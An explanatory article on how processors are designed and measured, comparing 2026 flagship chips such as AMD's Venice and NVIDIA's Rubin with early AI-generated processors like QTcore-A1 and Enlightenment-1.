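# The complexity gap between AI-designed chips and production processors

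## How a processor is designed and how its complexity is measured

A processor is a chip, or part of one, that carries out a program's instructions. It reads data from memory, calculates, writes back the results and determines which instruction comes next. A central processing unit (CPU) runs programs of every kind, while an AI accelerator specialises in the matrix multiplications that make up most of a neural network's computation. Human teams designed nearly all the processors now on sale, using software that automates much of the drawing and checking. Since 2023, some researchers and companies have used language models for more of the design work, and lately agents, which are models that run the design software, read its output and revise their work.

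An agent-designed chip is one for which an AI agent did most of the work of writing, testing and laying out the design files. An AI-assisted chip is designed by a human team that uses AI models for some blocks or tasks. The agent-designed chips so far are far smaller and simpler than commercial processors, though how much smaller depends on what one counts and on how close each design came to being a physical chip.

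### The design flow

Processor design starts with a specification, which names the instruction set and sets targets for power, performance and area (PPA). The instruction set is the list of commands that software can use. Common ones are x86-64, Arm and the free RISC-V. Architects then choose a microarchitecture, which is the way the hardware will carry out those instructions. Two processors with the same instruction set can run the same programs even if their internal designs have very little in common.

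Engineers describe the design at register-transfer level (RTL), usually in the Verilog language. RTL code defines what each register, a small store of bits, will hold after the next clock tick, given what all the registers hold now. A counter takes about one line, which sets the new value to the old value plus one. Large designs also include IP blocks, which are ready-made circuits, such as memory interfaces, that other companies license out.

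Verification means checking, before manufacture, that the RTL does what it should. Typically, a simulator runs test programs on the design and compares the results with those of a reference model, which is trusted software that follows the same instruction set. Testing every case is impossible, because an adder for two 64-bit numbers already has 2^128 possible inputs, and a processor's results also depend on what happened earlier. Verification now takes more of a CPU project's schedule than any other task.

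Next, a synthesis program translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. It picks the gates from a library of standard cells, small pre-drawn circuits with known size, delay and power. Layout software then gives every cell a position (placement) and draws the wires in several layers of metal (routing). If some signals arrive too late for the clock, designers change the circuit or the layout until all arrive in time. This process is called timing closure.

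*Priority-Aware Deficit Round Robin for AXI4 Bandwidth Fairness in ASAP-7nm Process* (2026), a study of circuits that allocate access to an on-chip bus, is a small example of this half of the flow. Synthesis targeted a clock cycle of 2 nanoseconds, or 500 MHz. The floorplan filled 60% of the core area with cells, and the tools rechecked timing, connectivity and design rules after each stage.

Before a layout goes to the factory, it has to pass a last round of checks. A design-rule check (DRC) finds shapes that are too narrow or too close together for the factory to print. A layout-versus-schematic check (LVS) works out which circuit the drawn shapes form and compares it with the netlist. Academic work sometimes skips part of this for lack of tools. *Bridging the Last Mile of Circuit Design* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that repair layouts, at first required only a clean DRC, because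 the certified LVS rules for its process need a 2018 version of a commercial program that few universities can still get. The team later wrote its own checker to audit the repaired circuits. A layout described as "clean" may therefore have passed only DRC, or both checks.

At tape-out, the designers send the finished layout to the factory, or foundry, as a GDSII file. The foundry makes masks from it, prints the circuit layer by layer on silicon wafers, and cuts the wafers into dies for packaging and testing. A logic error found at this point usually requires new masks and another wait, whereas an error found in RTL requires an edit and a rerun.

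### Four measures of size

The most familiar measure of complexity is the number of transistors. Area in square millimetres is another, but it depends on the factory's technology. To correct for this, engineers divide a circuit's area by the area of one two-input NAND gate made in the same technology, which gives its size in gate equivalents. Such a gate has four transistors, so 10,000 gate equivalents correspond to roughly 40,000 transistors. The conversion is approximate because transistor density varies between circuits.

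The fourth measure applies to FPGAs, chips whose logic users can reprogram. An FPGA builds logic from lookup tables (LUTs), small memories that store the output for every combination of a few inputs. Xilinx's *Gate Count Capacity Metrics for FPGAs* (1997) counts a four-input LUT as anywhere from one gate, if it replaces an inverter, to nine, if it computes a four-input exclusive-OR. Xilinx, then a leading FPGA maker, rated a block of three LUTs and two registers at 15 to 48 gates, with a practical average of 28.5, and at 128 gates when the block was used as memory. It warned that gate counts from different vendors are a poor basis for comparison.

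LUTs also have more inputs than they used to. According to AMD's *7 Series FPGAs Configurable Logic Block User Guide* (2025), 7 Series chips have six-input LUTs, but the industry often quotes capacity in "logic cells", each equal to an old four-input LUT plus a register. The same design therefore has different LUT and logic-cell counts.

The ratio between FPGA area and ordinary chip area varies with the type of circuit. *Quantifying the Gap Between FPGA and Custom CMOS to Aid Microarchitectural Design* (Wong, Betz and Rose, 2014) compares the area of commercial processors that existed in both forms. Whole cores took 17 to 27 times more area on an FPGA, but individual parts varied much more. Memories, adders and multipliers, for which FPGAs have dedicated circuits, needed only 2 to 7 times more. Multiplexers (switches that select one of several signals) and content-addressable memories (which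 search all their entries at once) needed over 100 times more. A design's LUT count therefore depends considerably on the kinds of circuit it contains.

LUT counts still give a sense of scale. AMD, which now owns Xilinx, reports that its 32-bit MicroBlaze core takes 629 LUTs in its smallest version and 3,512 in a version that can run Linux. Wong and colleagues cite an experiment with one core of Intel's Nehalem, a much larger PC and server design from 2008. Even without its second-level cache, the core needed about three times the capacity of the largest FPGA in its product family. The engineers split it across five FPGAs, where it ran at 520 kHz.

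### Why size and difficulty differ

All four measures count the circuitry in a chip, not the difficulty of designing it. The clearest example is cache, the fast memory on the processor chip. Cache usually stores each bit in an SRAM cell made of six transistors, and once engineers have a good cell, they repeat it.

AMD sells processors in which a die containing only extra cache sits on top of a die with eight CPU cores. Gwennap's *AMD Ships 3D V-Cache Processors* reports that the cache die holds 64 megabytes. That is about 537 million bits, and at six transistors per bit, the data cells alone need 3.2 billion transistors. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Shares New Second-Gen 3D V-Cache Chiplet Details, up to 2.5 TB/s* lists the first version of the cache die at 4.7 billion transistors in 41 mm², and the Zen 3 core die beneath it at 4.15 billion in 80.7 mm². Both are 7 nm parts, so the cache die has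 more transistors in about half the area. A reader could not tell from either figure that the cache die is mostly a repeated pattern, while the core die has eight complete processor cores and a good deal of cache of its own.

Transistor count can overstate or understate the complexity of an agent-designed chip. A high count may come mostly from memory or from one arithmetic unit repeated many times, while a chip with a low count may still have intricate control logic. The count is a first indication of complexity, but the list of features inside the chip is usually a better one.

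### Process nodes and design kits

Manufacturers name each generation of their technology, called a process node, after a length, such as 130 nm, 7 nm or 2 nm. Until the 1990s, the name matched the length of a transistor's gate, the part that switches the current. *The Node Is Nonsense*, by the journalist Samuel K. Moore, gives the examples of a 130 nm node with 70 nm gates and Intel's 22 nm node with 26 nm gates. At the 7 nm node, the gates are about 15 nm long, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Experts Invent a New Way to Track Semiconductor Technology*.

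Node names still follow the order of the generations, and a newer node fits more transistors into the same area. Moore gives about 100 million transistors per square millimetre as typical of 7 nm. Density also varies by circuit. The cache die has about 115 million per square millimetre and the core die 51 million, based on the AMD figures.

To design for a node, engineers need its process design kit (PDK). Shaji (2026), writing for All About Circuits, says a full kit contains the electrical properties of the wiring, measured data on the standard cells and memories, and the design rules. Foundries usually protect these files with strict non-disclosure agreements, according to Skillsurf's *Introduction to the PDKs*. Many also want a commitment to tape out before they provide a kit. The *NSF Integrated Circuit Research, Education and Workforce Development Workshop Final Report* (2023) describes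 the resulting circular problem, in which a team needs a funded plan to get the kit it needs to plan the chip.

The open kits for real factories are for old nodes. The American foundry SkyWater publishes one for its 130 nm process, with the rules and cell libraries for chips it can make. Researchers without a foundry agreement mostly use ASAP7 for anything resembling a modern node. Clark, Vashishtha and colleagues describe it in *ASAP7* as a predictive 7 nm kit, based on realistic assumptions about such a process and not tied to any foundry. The Arizona State University group that developed the kit with Arm states on its *ASAP* page that the resulting designs cannot be manufactured.

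ASAP7's design rules are demanding, and its wire spacing is close to that of commercial 7 nm processes, so a tool or agent that handles them has done real layout work. But VLSIDA's *ASU/ARM ASAP7 Predictive 7 nm FinFET PDK*, a tutorial from a chip-design research group, warns that the kit's timing, power and area figures are meaningful only relative to one another and do not predict how a real 7 nm chip would perform. The kit's memory blocks are placeholders, which matters for any processor with caches.

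Clock speed estimates also depend on the assumed transistor speed and temperature. ASAP7 includes data for typical, slow and fast transistors, and designers normally check a clock speed against the slow ones because some manufactured chips will be slow. The 500 MHz bus study used the data for typical transistors at 25 °C. This is fair for comparing three circuits, which was the study's purpose, but would give an optimistic clock speed for manufactured chips.

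### Microarchitectural features

The features below are listed roughly from easier to harder to build, though the order is debatable in places. For instance, a simple cache is much easier to build than an out-of-order core.

- A pipeline splits the work on each instruction into stages, so that the processor can decode one instruction while it executes the one before.
- Forwarding hands a fresh result straight to a following instruction that needs it, without waiting for the result to reach its register. If the designer overlooks one combination of instructions, the program silently gets an old value.
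- Branch prediction guesses which way a conditional jump will go and keeps the pipeline full on that basis. After a wrong guess the processor has to discard the work and leave no trace of it.
- Multiple issue means starting two or more instructions in the same clock cycle. The hardware must first check whether any of them depends on another.
- An out-of-order core runs instructions as soon as their inputs are ready and then restores program order, so that software never notices. The bookkeeping is expensive: in the FPGA version of Nehalem that Wong and colleagues cite, it took around 45% of the core's LUTs.
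- Caches keep copies of recently used data close to the core. The storage is repetitive, as in AMD's cache die, and most of the difficulty lies in the control logic, which has to handle missing data and several unfinished requests at once.
- Virtual memory gives each program its own private range of addresses, which the hardware translates into real ones on every access. If a translation is missing, the processor must stop at exactly the right instruction, let the operating system step in, and resume.
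- Coherence keeps the caches of several cores in agreement when one core changes data of which the others hold copies. Errors here may depend on the precise order in which messages cross the chip, so they are hard to provoke in a test.

### What CoreMark measures

Small processors often come with a CoreMark score. The industry consortium EEMBC maintains this benchmark for the processors in embedded systems, from 8-bit microcontrollers to 64-bit chips. The program sorts and searches lists, does arithmetic on small matrices, and checks whether a string of characters is a valid number. It also computes checksums, partly to confirm that the processor's results are correct.

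A CoreMark score is the number of rounds of the benchmark that a processor completes per second. In *EEMBC's Dhrystone Killer*, Halfhill (2009) ran 40,000 rounds on a 1.2 GHz Intel Core 2 Duo in 12.39 seconds, for a score of about 3,228. Dividing by the clock frequency in megahertz gives 2.7 CoreMark/MHz, a rough measure of how much work a core does in each clock cycle.

The score also depends on the compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions. Gal-On and Levy's *Exploring CoreMark* lists the same 40 MHz microcontroller at 1.86 CoreMark/MHz with one compiler setting and 1.29 with another that favours compact code. Small differences between two published scores may therefore have little to do with the hardware.

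A bigger limitation is that CoreMark barely tests memory. It needs only 2 kilobytes for its data, so that it can run on the smallest microcontrollers. The whole benchmark fits in the cache of most processors that have one, so the core rarely waits for the slower memory outside the chip. In Halfhill's words, the benchmark "simulates a perfect memory system". AMD's cache die, which AMD added for programs that need far more than 2 kilobytes, could hold CoreMark's data more than 30,000 times over. A core with a little on-chip memory and no caches can therefore get a respectable CoreMark/MHz score even if its designer solved none of the problems at the end of the feature list. CoreMark also has no floating-point arithmetic (calculation with fractional numbers), and its standard form uses a single core, so it doesn't test coherence.

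### The stages a design can reach

A simulated design is RTL that a software simulator can run. It has passed the tests its makers tried, but its clock speed is still unknown. CoreMark can run at this stage to give an estimate, but an official score requires a run of at least ten seconds on the target processor. At 500 MHz, ten seconds is five billion clock cycles, far more than an RTL simulator can comfortably simulate for a whole core.

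A laid-out design has a GDSII file, and timing software calculates its clock speed. ASAP7 is not a real manufacturing process, so a design laid out for it needs a new layout before it can be manufactured. Multiplying a simulated CoreMark/MHz by an ASAP7 clock speed gives a calculated score that has not been measured on a physical chip.

A design running on an FPGA is working hardware. It can run for billions of cycles and perhaps boot an operating system, which exposes errors that short simulations miss. It runs more slowly than a dedicated chip would, and it does not verify a chip layout. A project may therefore do either the FPGA stage or the layout first, or do only one of them.

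A design counts as fabricated once it has come back from the factory as silicon and someone has measured it. That may be months after tape-out, and until then the chip is only taped out and nobody knows whether it works. A handful of working samples is strong evidence that the logic and layout are sound. For volume production, the company must also be able to make the chip in large numbers, with few enough rejects to earn money, and the chip must keep working for years in customers' machines.

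## What production CPUs and AI accelerators contain

AMD and NVIDIA, two of the largest designers of data-centre chips, introduced new flagships in 2026. AMD's server CPU, code-named Venice, is the sixth generation of its EPYC line. AMD launched its AI accelerator, the Instinct MI455X, in July, and NVIDIA announced its accelerator, Rubin, in January. Both accelerators are GPUs, which began as graphics hardware and consist largely of identical arithmetic blocks.

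| | EPYC Venice, 256-core version | Instinct MI455X | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Server CPU | AI accelerator | AI accelerator |
| Transistors | 203 billion | 320 billion | 336 billion |
| Process | 2 nm and 6 nm | 2 nm and 3 nm | 3 nm |
| Compute dies | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Other dies | 2 for input and output | 2 for cache and memory control, 2 for input and output | input and output |
| Processing units | 256 cores | 256 work group processors | 224 streaming multiprocessors |
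| Memory | 16 channels of DDR5 | 432 GB of HBM4 | 288 GB of HBM4 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s | 23.3 TB/s | 22 TB/s |

Most of these figures come from the manufacturers: AMD's launch slides (2026), AMD's white paper on the accelerator and a technical article by NVIDIA. The transistor count for Venice is less certain because it comes from a news report, Digital Citizen's *AMD EPYC Venice Launches With Up to 256 Zen 6 Cores*. DDR5 is ordinary server memory on separate modules. HBM4 consists of stacks of memory dies beside the processor in the same package, which allows many more connections to the processor.

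The 256-core Venice is rated at 600 W. AMD has not published a figure for the MI455X, but ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* (2026) puts it above 2 kW, because a rack of 72 draws more than 245 kW.

### The largest die a factory can print

All three products have several dies in one package, partly because manufacturing limits the size of a die. A lithography machine projects a mask's pattern onto the wafer one rectangle at a time. In standard machines the rectangle measures at most 26 by 33 mm, so an ordinary die cannot be larger than 858 mm². The newest machines, which print finer detail, expose only half that area at once.

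NVIDIA describes Rubin's two compute dies as "reticle limited", meaning each is about as large as the lithography machine can print. Together they would cover around 1,700 mm². AMD uses smaller dies. Before the launch, the news site Wccftech reported an estimate of 155 mm² for each Venice compute die, and in another article it gave 375 mm² for each input/output die. If both estimates are right, Venice's ten dies total nearly 2,000 mm². ServeTheHome says AMD is not disclosing die sizes for the MI455X.

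Cerebras, another maker of AI accelerators, gets around the limit by wiring neighbouring exposures together and selling most of a wafer as one processor. According to AMD's slides, which present Cerebras as a partner, the processor has 900,000 small cores and 44 GB of on-chip memory.

### Inside one large core

Venice uses AMD's Zen 6 core, and AMD has so far withheld the details of the core's microarchitecture, according to xpu.pub's *AMD Scales Epyc 9006 “Venice” to 256 Cores*. Tom's Hardware found in an AMD document for software developers that the core can dispatch eight operations per cycle and run two threads (independent streams of instructions) at once. Much more is known about its predecessor, Zen 5, because Cohen and Subramony (2024) presented the design at an industry conference in *Next Generation “Zen 5” Core*.

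Work in a Zen 5 core begins with the branch predictor, which chooses the addresses to fetch instructions from. It uses a method called TAGE, which keeps several tables, each indexed by a different length of recent branch history, and normally uses the prediction from the longest history that has a match. A separate table stores the destinations of earlier jumps. WikiChip's *Zen 5* lists about 16,000 entries in the first level of this table, up from 1,500 in Zen 4.

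The decoders then work out which operation each instruction specifies. An x86-64 instruction can be 1 to 15 bytes long, so finding where the next one starts takes some work. Zen 5 has two decoders that each handle four instructions per cycle. When the core runs two threads, each thread gets its own decoder, according to AMD's slides in Wccftech's *AMD Zen 5 Core Architecture Breakdown At Hot Chips*. The core can often skip this stage by reusing already decoded instructions from a small cache.

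The core then renames registers. A traditional x86-64 program can refer to only 16 general-purpose registers, but the core has 240 physical ones. It assigns each result a new physical register, so a later instruction cannot overwrite a value that an earlier one still needs. The core renames up to eight operations per cycle and records them in program order in a list called the reorder buffer.

Operations then wait in queues for one of six arithmetic units or four address units. The reorder buffer holds 448 operations, compared with 320 in Zen 4, according to PC Gamer's *AMD Zen 5 architecture*. The core can finalize up to eight results per cycle, in program order. If it mispredicts a branch, it may have to discard hundreds of operations and restore the earlier register assignments.

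At eight per cycle, 448 operations keep the core busy for 56 cycles, or about 11 nanoseconds at 5 GHz. That is too short to cover a main memory access, which takes closer to 100 nanoseconds, so the core depends on its caches. Each Zen 5 core has a 32 KB instruction cache, a 48 KB data cache and a 1 MB second-level cache. Groups of cores share a third-level cache, which in the 256-core Venice is 128 MB for every 32 cores.

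Virtual memory adds another lookup to each of these accesses. The operating system keeps the address translations in a table with four or five levels, and the core stores recent translations in small memories of its own. In Zen 5, the larger of the two for data has 4,096 entries. When a translation is missing from these memories, the core reads the table level by level. A virtual machine has a second table underneath the first, so a four-level lookup there takes up to 24 memory reads.

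Many of the difficult cases come from interactions between these mechanisms. For example, a read from an address with no valid translation normally makes the core call the operating system. But if the read came after a wrongly guessed branch, it was never part of the program's correct execution, so the core has to hold the error back until it has checked the guess.

AMD designs a core like this once and copies it. Each compute die in the largest Venice has 32 copies of a compact version called Zen 6c, and the package has eight of these dies. Memory cells account for many of the remaining transistors. At six transistors per bit, the data cells of the 1 GB third-level cache need about 52 billion transistors, a quarter of the reported total.

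NVIDIA's Vera, a server CPU that accompanies Rubin, has only 88 cores but more transistors than Venice, 227 billion according to Wccftech.

### What surrounds the cores

Many circuits in a server processor move data, control power, find faults or protect secrets rather than do computing for the user's program. Each has its own specification and ways to fail.

Venice's coherent interconnect must keep the caches of 256 cores on eight dies in agreement. It also extends outside the package, because the CPU can cache data from an MI455X's memory over a link that carries up to 256 GB/s. NVIDIA's equivalent link between Vera and Rubin carries 1,800 GB/s.

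Memory controllers schedule reads and writes to DRAM, refresh its contents before they fade, and correct errors. Venice has 16 memory channels, each 8 bytes wide and capable of 12.8 billion transfers per second, which gives the 1.6 TB/s in the table. The MI455X has 12 stacks of HBM4 with 2,048 data lines each, or 24,576 in total, and each line carries about 7.6 billion bits per second at full speed.

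Other links connect the chip to network cards, storage and further accelerators. The 256-core Venice has up to 96 lanes of PCIe 6, the current standard for such connections. The MI455X has 72 lanes, each running at 200 gigabits per second, used only to exchange data with other GPUs in its rack. At these speeds the signal arrives badly distorted, and the receiver needs analogue circuits to recover it. Ordinary RTL code cannot fully describe those circuits, and companies often buy them as IP blocks.

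The 256-core Venice has a base clock of 2.55 GHz and can reach 4.1 GHz if its temperature and power allow. A power-management system continually adjusts the clock speed while the chip runs. Venice also has a new feature that distributes a single power budget dynamically, according to ITdaily's *AMD Epyc Venice*.

Chips include test circuits and spare parts because a factory cannot make every die perfect. Designers usually connect a chip's registers into long chains, so that a test machine can load any pattern of bits, run the clock briefly and read out the result. Each MI455X compute die has two spare work group processors in addition to the 32 in use (xpu.pub, 2026). Similarly, AMD's 16-core EPYC 9176F CPU apparently has four 12-core compute dies with only 4 cores switched on in each.

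Because faults can also appear after the sale, the MI455X checks its memory for errors and can retire a faulty region while the rest stays in use. Its hardware root of trust blocks untrusted firmware, and it can encrypt its traffic with other GPUs. An operator can divide it into up to eight partitions for different customers, and the hardware keeps the partitions separate. It also has 40 JPEG decoders, presumably because images are a common input to AI models.

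### Small commercial cores and open designs

Most processors on the market are much simpler than Venice. In 2009, Arm introduced the Cortex-M0, a 32-bit core for cheap microcontrollers. Its smallest configuration has a published size of under 12,000 gates, or about 48,000 transistors by the conversion used earlier. The core has a three-stage pipeline and no caches, branch prediction or virtual memory. Manufacturers have shipped very large numbers of chips that use it.

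Rubin has about seven million times as many transistors as the Arm core, though this somewhat overstates the gap because the Arm figure leaves out the memory and other circuits on the same chip. Prices also differ widely. AMD lists the 256-core Venice at $14,904, while a simple Cortex-M0 microcontroller can cost well under a dollar. An agent-designed core can be as large as a core in volume production and still be millions of times smaller than a flagship chip, so whether it has reached "production complexity" depends on the product it is compared with.

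Universities and research institutes have designed cores that fall between these extremes and published their source code. The best known is BOOM, the Berkeley Out-of-Order Machine, which began mainly as the work of one doctoral student, Christopher Celio. The 2015 version was roughly 9,000 lines of Chisel, a language that generates Verilog. It could run Linux and scored 3.91 CoreMark/MHz. In a 45 nm process, the core measured 0.47 mm² without caches. That is very roughly half a million gate equivalents, or about 40 times the size of a Cortex-M0.

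Those 9,000 lines exclude the caches and the circuits around the core, which BOOM reused from Rocket, an earlier Berkeley design, so that Celio could concentrate on out-of-order execution. Berkeley researchers later fabricated a version of BOOM in 28 nm. SonicBOOM, a 2020 redesign, added a TAGE branch predictor and reached 6.2 CoreMark/MHz. Its largest standard configuration decodes four instructions per cycle and tracks 128 in flight, well short of Zen 5.

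XiangShan, from the Institute of Computing Technology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, comes closer to commercial cores. The team began work on its code in June 2020 and taped out the first generation in a 28 nm process in July 2021. That version decodes six instructions per cycle and has a 192-entry reorder buffer. Further generations have followed with support from companies.

The two projects suggest that a small human team can build an out-of-order core that boots an operating system. They are a fairer standard for an AI agent than Venice, because the task is similar in scope and the designs are open to inspection. But their code is public, so a language model may well have seen it in training, which would give an agent writing a similar core an advantage the original teams did not have.

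### Team size, cost and schedule

*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) states that a new leading-edge chip costs "well over $400M" and takes 18 to 36 months, even with hundreds of engineers. The paper calls this much-quoted estimate "widely understood" but cites no source. Verkor, the company behind the paper, builds a chip-design agent, so it has a commercial interest in a high estimate of what design costs without one.

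Independent estimates are of the same order as Verkor's $400 million. In 2018 the consultancy International Business Strategies put the cost of designing a chip at about $298 million for 7 nm and $542 million for 5 nm. Both figures are modelled estimates for a large, complicated chip and include software. A company that reuses most of an earlier design may spend far less. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that Blackwell, the generation before Rubin, had cost around $10 billion to develop, though that presumably covers much more than the layout of one GPU. Verkor's figure is plausible for a large new chip at a modern node, but flagship accelerator programmes cost more and most other chips cost less.

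AMD said its first Zen core, released in 2017, took more than two million hours of engineering over four years. At 2,000 hours per person per year, that is an average of about 250 people, which fits Verkor's "hundreds".

The schedule fits less well, because four years is longer than Verkor's upper limit of 36 months. AMD's current plans also suggest a longer schedule, since xpu.pub reports that the company has already started on Zen 8, which is due in 2030. This is probably because a new core takes longer to develop than a new chip. AMD can release a server processor every two years because several teams work in parallel and each new product reuses most of its parts from earlier ones. Verkor's 18 to 36 months may be reasonable for a chip that starts with proven cores and IP blocks.

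Verkor says a single tape-out can cost tens of millions of dollars. This is one reason companies spend so much on verification, which Verkor says is often more than half of the total.

### How much flagship chips grew from 2023 to 2026

AMD's top accelerator at the end of 2023, the MI300X, had 153 billion transistors. Its 2025 successor had 185 billion (Tom's Hardware, *AMD announces MI350X and MI355X AI GPUs*), and the MI455X has 320 billion. The count slightly more than doubled in under three years, mostly in the last step, when AMD moved its compute dies to 2 nm.

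NVIDIA's transistor count grew faster. The H100, its flagship in 2023, had 80 billion transistors. Blackwell followed in 2024 with 208 billion, and Rubin has 336 billion, 4.2 times as many as the H100. But the H100 was a single 814 mm² die, already close to the exposure limit, while Blackwell and Rubin each have two large dies. The count per large die at most roughly doubled. The rest of the growth came from adding a second die to the package, which NVIDIA could do with a very fast link between the two dies and without having to design the arithmetic blocks twice.

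The highest core count among AMD's server CPUs rose from 128 in 2023 to 192 in 2024 and 256 in 2026. Between 2024 and 2026, the L3 cache of the model with the most cores also grew from 384 MB to 1,024 MB. The added data cells alone contain about 32 billion transistors.

The internal features changed more slowly than the totals. From Zen 4 to Zen 5, the reorder buffer grew by 40% and the dispatch width rose from six operations to eight, but both cores had every feature listed in the previous section. The MI455X changed more. ServeTheHome considers it AMD's largest redesign of a server GPU in over a decade, but found few new high-level features in it. An agent-designed chip that stayed the same size from 2023 to 2026 would have fallen behind by a factor of two to four in transistor count, but it would have lacked much the same set of mechanisms throughout.

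## The first AI-generated processors, 2023 to 2025

The first processors that their makers credited to AI date from 2023. They are the starting point for the agent-designed chips of 2026, although none quite fits that description. A chatbot wrote the Verilog for one, and a human engineer did the testing. Two larger ones came from a learning method without a language model. By 2025, agents could run the whole design flow, but their published results were test exercises, not chips.

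### An 8-bit processor written in conversation

*Chip-Chat* (Blocklove, Garg and colleagues, 2023) paired OpenAI's GPT-4 with an experienced hardware engineer from the research team, which had its roots at New York University (NYU). The team designed for Tiny Tapeout, which puts many small designs on one shared chip, in this case made in SkyWater's 130 nm process. Tiny Tapeout limited them to 1,000 standard cells, eight input bits and eight output bits.

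The resulting processor, QTcore-A1, keeps the number it is working on in a single register. It has 24 instructions and no pipeline, so it fetches an instruction in one clock cycle and executes it in the next. A program and its data share 17 bytes of memory, one of which handles input and output. The layout has 999 logic cells and 168 flip-flops, circuits that store one bit each. A flip-flop is about as large as five or six NAND gates, so the processor probably comes to 2,000 or 3,000 gate equivalents. Arm's Cortex-M0 has just under 12,000. On an FPGA, QTcore-A1 needed 268 LUTs, less than half as many as AMD's smallest MicroBlaze.

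GPT-4 wrote most of the specification and all the Verilog except the wrapper that connects the processor to the shared chip. The model could process only about 16,000 characters at a time, so the engineer split the work into subtasks, gave each its own conversation, and copied the growing specification from one conversation to the next. The work took 125 messages, and 65 times the engineer discarded an answer and asked for a new one. It lasted almost 23 hours because OpenAI limited the number of messages, though the model spent less than 100 minutes generating text.

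GPT-4 was much worse at testing. It repeatedly failed to write usable testbenches, the code that feeds inputs to a design and checks its outputs, and many of its attempts did not compile. Blocklove and colleagues suspect that its training data contained few good examples. The engineer wrote the test programs instead, covering all 24 instructions in simulation and on an FPGA. The tests revealed faults in both the specification and the code. For example, the processor's short forward branch skipped two instructions, too few to get past the sequence needed for a longer jump. GPT-4 could usually repair a fault once the engineer described it, but the team thought it was unlikely to produce a design without help.

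Hammond Pearce, one of the team, then developed a successor called QTcore-C1. According to its project page at Efabless, a company that arranged fabrication for small designs, GPT-4 again wrote everything below the wrapper and Pearce wrote the testbenches. The design won an Efabless contest in June 2023, and the prize included fabrication. NYU Tandon's *From “Chip Chat” to “Chip In Hand”* confirms that the chip came back from the factory, but gives no clock speed or test results. The contest win is evidence only about the design, because it came before the chip was made, though NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *ChipChat* (2024) presents it as proof that the chip was viable.

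### A processor learned from examples

A team at the Institute of Computing Technology in Beijing, where XiangShan also began, took a different approach. In *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design*, Cheng, Jin and colleagues (2023) generated a 32-bit RISC-V core from examples of its inputs and outputs. Each example gives an instruction, the contents of the registers before it runs, and what they should contain afterwards. The team took the examples from ordinary verification material. These were old test programs and random inputs with answers from a software simulator, so a reference model had to exist before the learning could start.

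Each of the core's 1,826 output bits is a function of up to 1,798 input bits. The learning program begins by guessing that an output bit is always 0, or always 1, and checks the guess on a sample of inputs. If the guess is sometimes wrong, the program picks one input bit, x, and splits the function F in two:

F = (not x) · F₀ + x · F₁

Here F₀ is the function when x is 0, and F₁ is the function when x is 1. The program guesses a constant for each half, checks again, and keeps splitting until the guesses fit all the samples. Each time, it splits on the input bit that removes the most errors. The result is a branching diagram of yes-or-no decisions, which a simple conversion turns into Verilog.

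The diagram could double in size with every split, so the program limits its growth by merging branches that gave identical outputs on every sample. In the team's worked example, an adder for two 8-bit numbers, merging and a good choice of input bits reduced the diagram from about 65,000 nodes to 139.

The program finished in under five hours on a cluster of 68 servers. Cheng and colleagues compare this with about 5,000 working hours for a human-designed core with the same registers, and report a thousandfold saving. The comparison covers only the core. People first had to build the simulator and tests that provided the examples, and then had to lay out the chip and supply its other circuits.

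The team sent the layout to a factory in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT was released. The finished 65 nm chip ran at 300 MHz, booted Linux and ran programs from a standard CPU test suite. *Automated CPU Design by Learning from Input-Output Examples*, the 2024 conference version of the work, calls the chip Enlightenment-1. The chip performed about as well as Intel's 80486SX of 1991 on Dhrystone, the benchmark that CoreMark was meant to replace.

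Cheng and colleagues also write that their program discovered the von Neumann architecture, because the diagram begins with something like a control unit, followed by something like an arithmetic unit. This claim seems overstated, because some bits in a RISC-V instruction specify the operation and others specify the data, so a program that selects the most informative bits would probably split on the operation first.

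### Why four million gates performed like a 486

Cheng and colleagues report that their core has more than four million logic gates. Intel's 486 had 1.2 million transistors, equivalent to about 300,000 gates. By these figures, the learned core needed 13 times as many gates for the same performance.

The finished circuit can hardly contain four million gates, though. The core measures 0.276 mm², so at four transistors per gate it would have 58 million transistors per square millimetre. That is denser than AMD's 7 nm Zen 3 die and far beyond what a 65 nm process can achieve. A NAND gate at 65 nm typically takes about 1.4 square micrometres, which would make the core roughly 200,000 gate equivalents, fewer than the 486.

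The most likely explanation is that the team counted gates before synthesis had simplified the circuit. The diagram for the whole core has around a million nodes, each a small switch that takes three or four gates, so the total is close to the published number. Much of that logic is redundant. The example adder's 139 nodes correspond to more than 400 gates, while a textbook 8-bit adder needs about 40. Arithmetic is awkward to express as a series of decisions about single bits. Synthesis software can remove much of the excess.

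Even a compact version of the circuit would have been slow. Enlightenment-1 ran at 300 MHz and the 486SX at only 16 to 33 MHz, yet Enlightenment-1 did no more work per second. It completed about 16,000 rounds of the Dhrystone benchmark per second. A round takes very roughly 300 instructions on a simple RISC-V core, so the chip finished one instruction about every 60 cycles. In a later paper, the team classed it as a single-cycle design, which should finish one instruction per cycle, so it presumably spent most of its time waiting for memory. The 486 had a pipeline and 8 KB of cache, while registers made up only 4% of the learned core's area.

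Such features were missing because the program learned only from examples of what the registers should contain after each instruction. Caches, pipelines and branch predictors change how soon those values arrive, but not the values themselves, so the program couldn't learn them from the examples. When the team added the internal states of a two-stage pipeline to the examples, the program produced a faster core, which ran at 600 MHz, but people had decided that there should be a pipeline and where to divide it.

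### QiMeng-CPU-v2

The same institute addressed this weakness two years later. *QiMeng-CPU-v2* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a single-cycle core like the earlier one and adds hardware that lets it run up to four instructions at once. An instruction often needs the result of the one before it, so the processor predicts that result from data it has used recently.

The predictor has two parts, and the team trained both before manufacture. One part selects which data to keep in a small buffer. The team found a good selection by simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse choice to avoid getting stuck early. The other part is a decision diagram of the earlier kind, which determines whether the stored data give the right value. If the diagram cannot determine this, the processor waits. A wrong value would corrupt the running program, so the team trained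 the diagram until it made no errors and then checked it with a solver that can prove logical statements. Memory, the address of the next instruction and registers each have a separate predictor with a 2 KB buffer.

The processor ran Linux and a set of standard programs on an FPGA, executing more than a trillion instructions without a functional error. That is a serious test for a research design, though a 1 GHz processor that completes one instruction per cycle executes a trillion instructions in about 17 minutes. The team was taping out a 28 nm version when the paper appeared.

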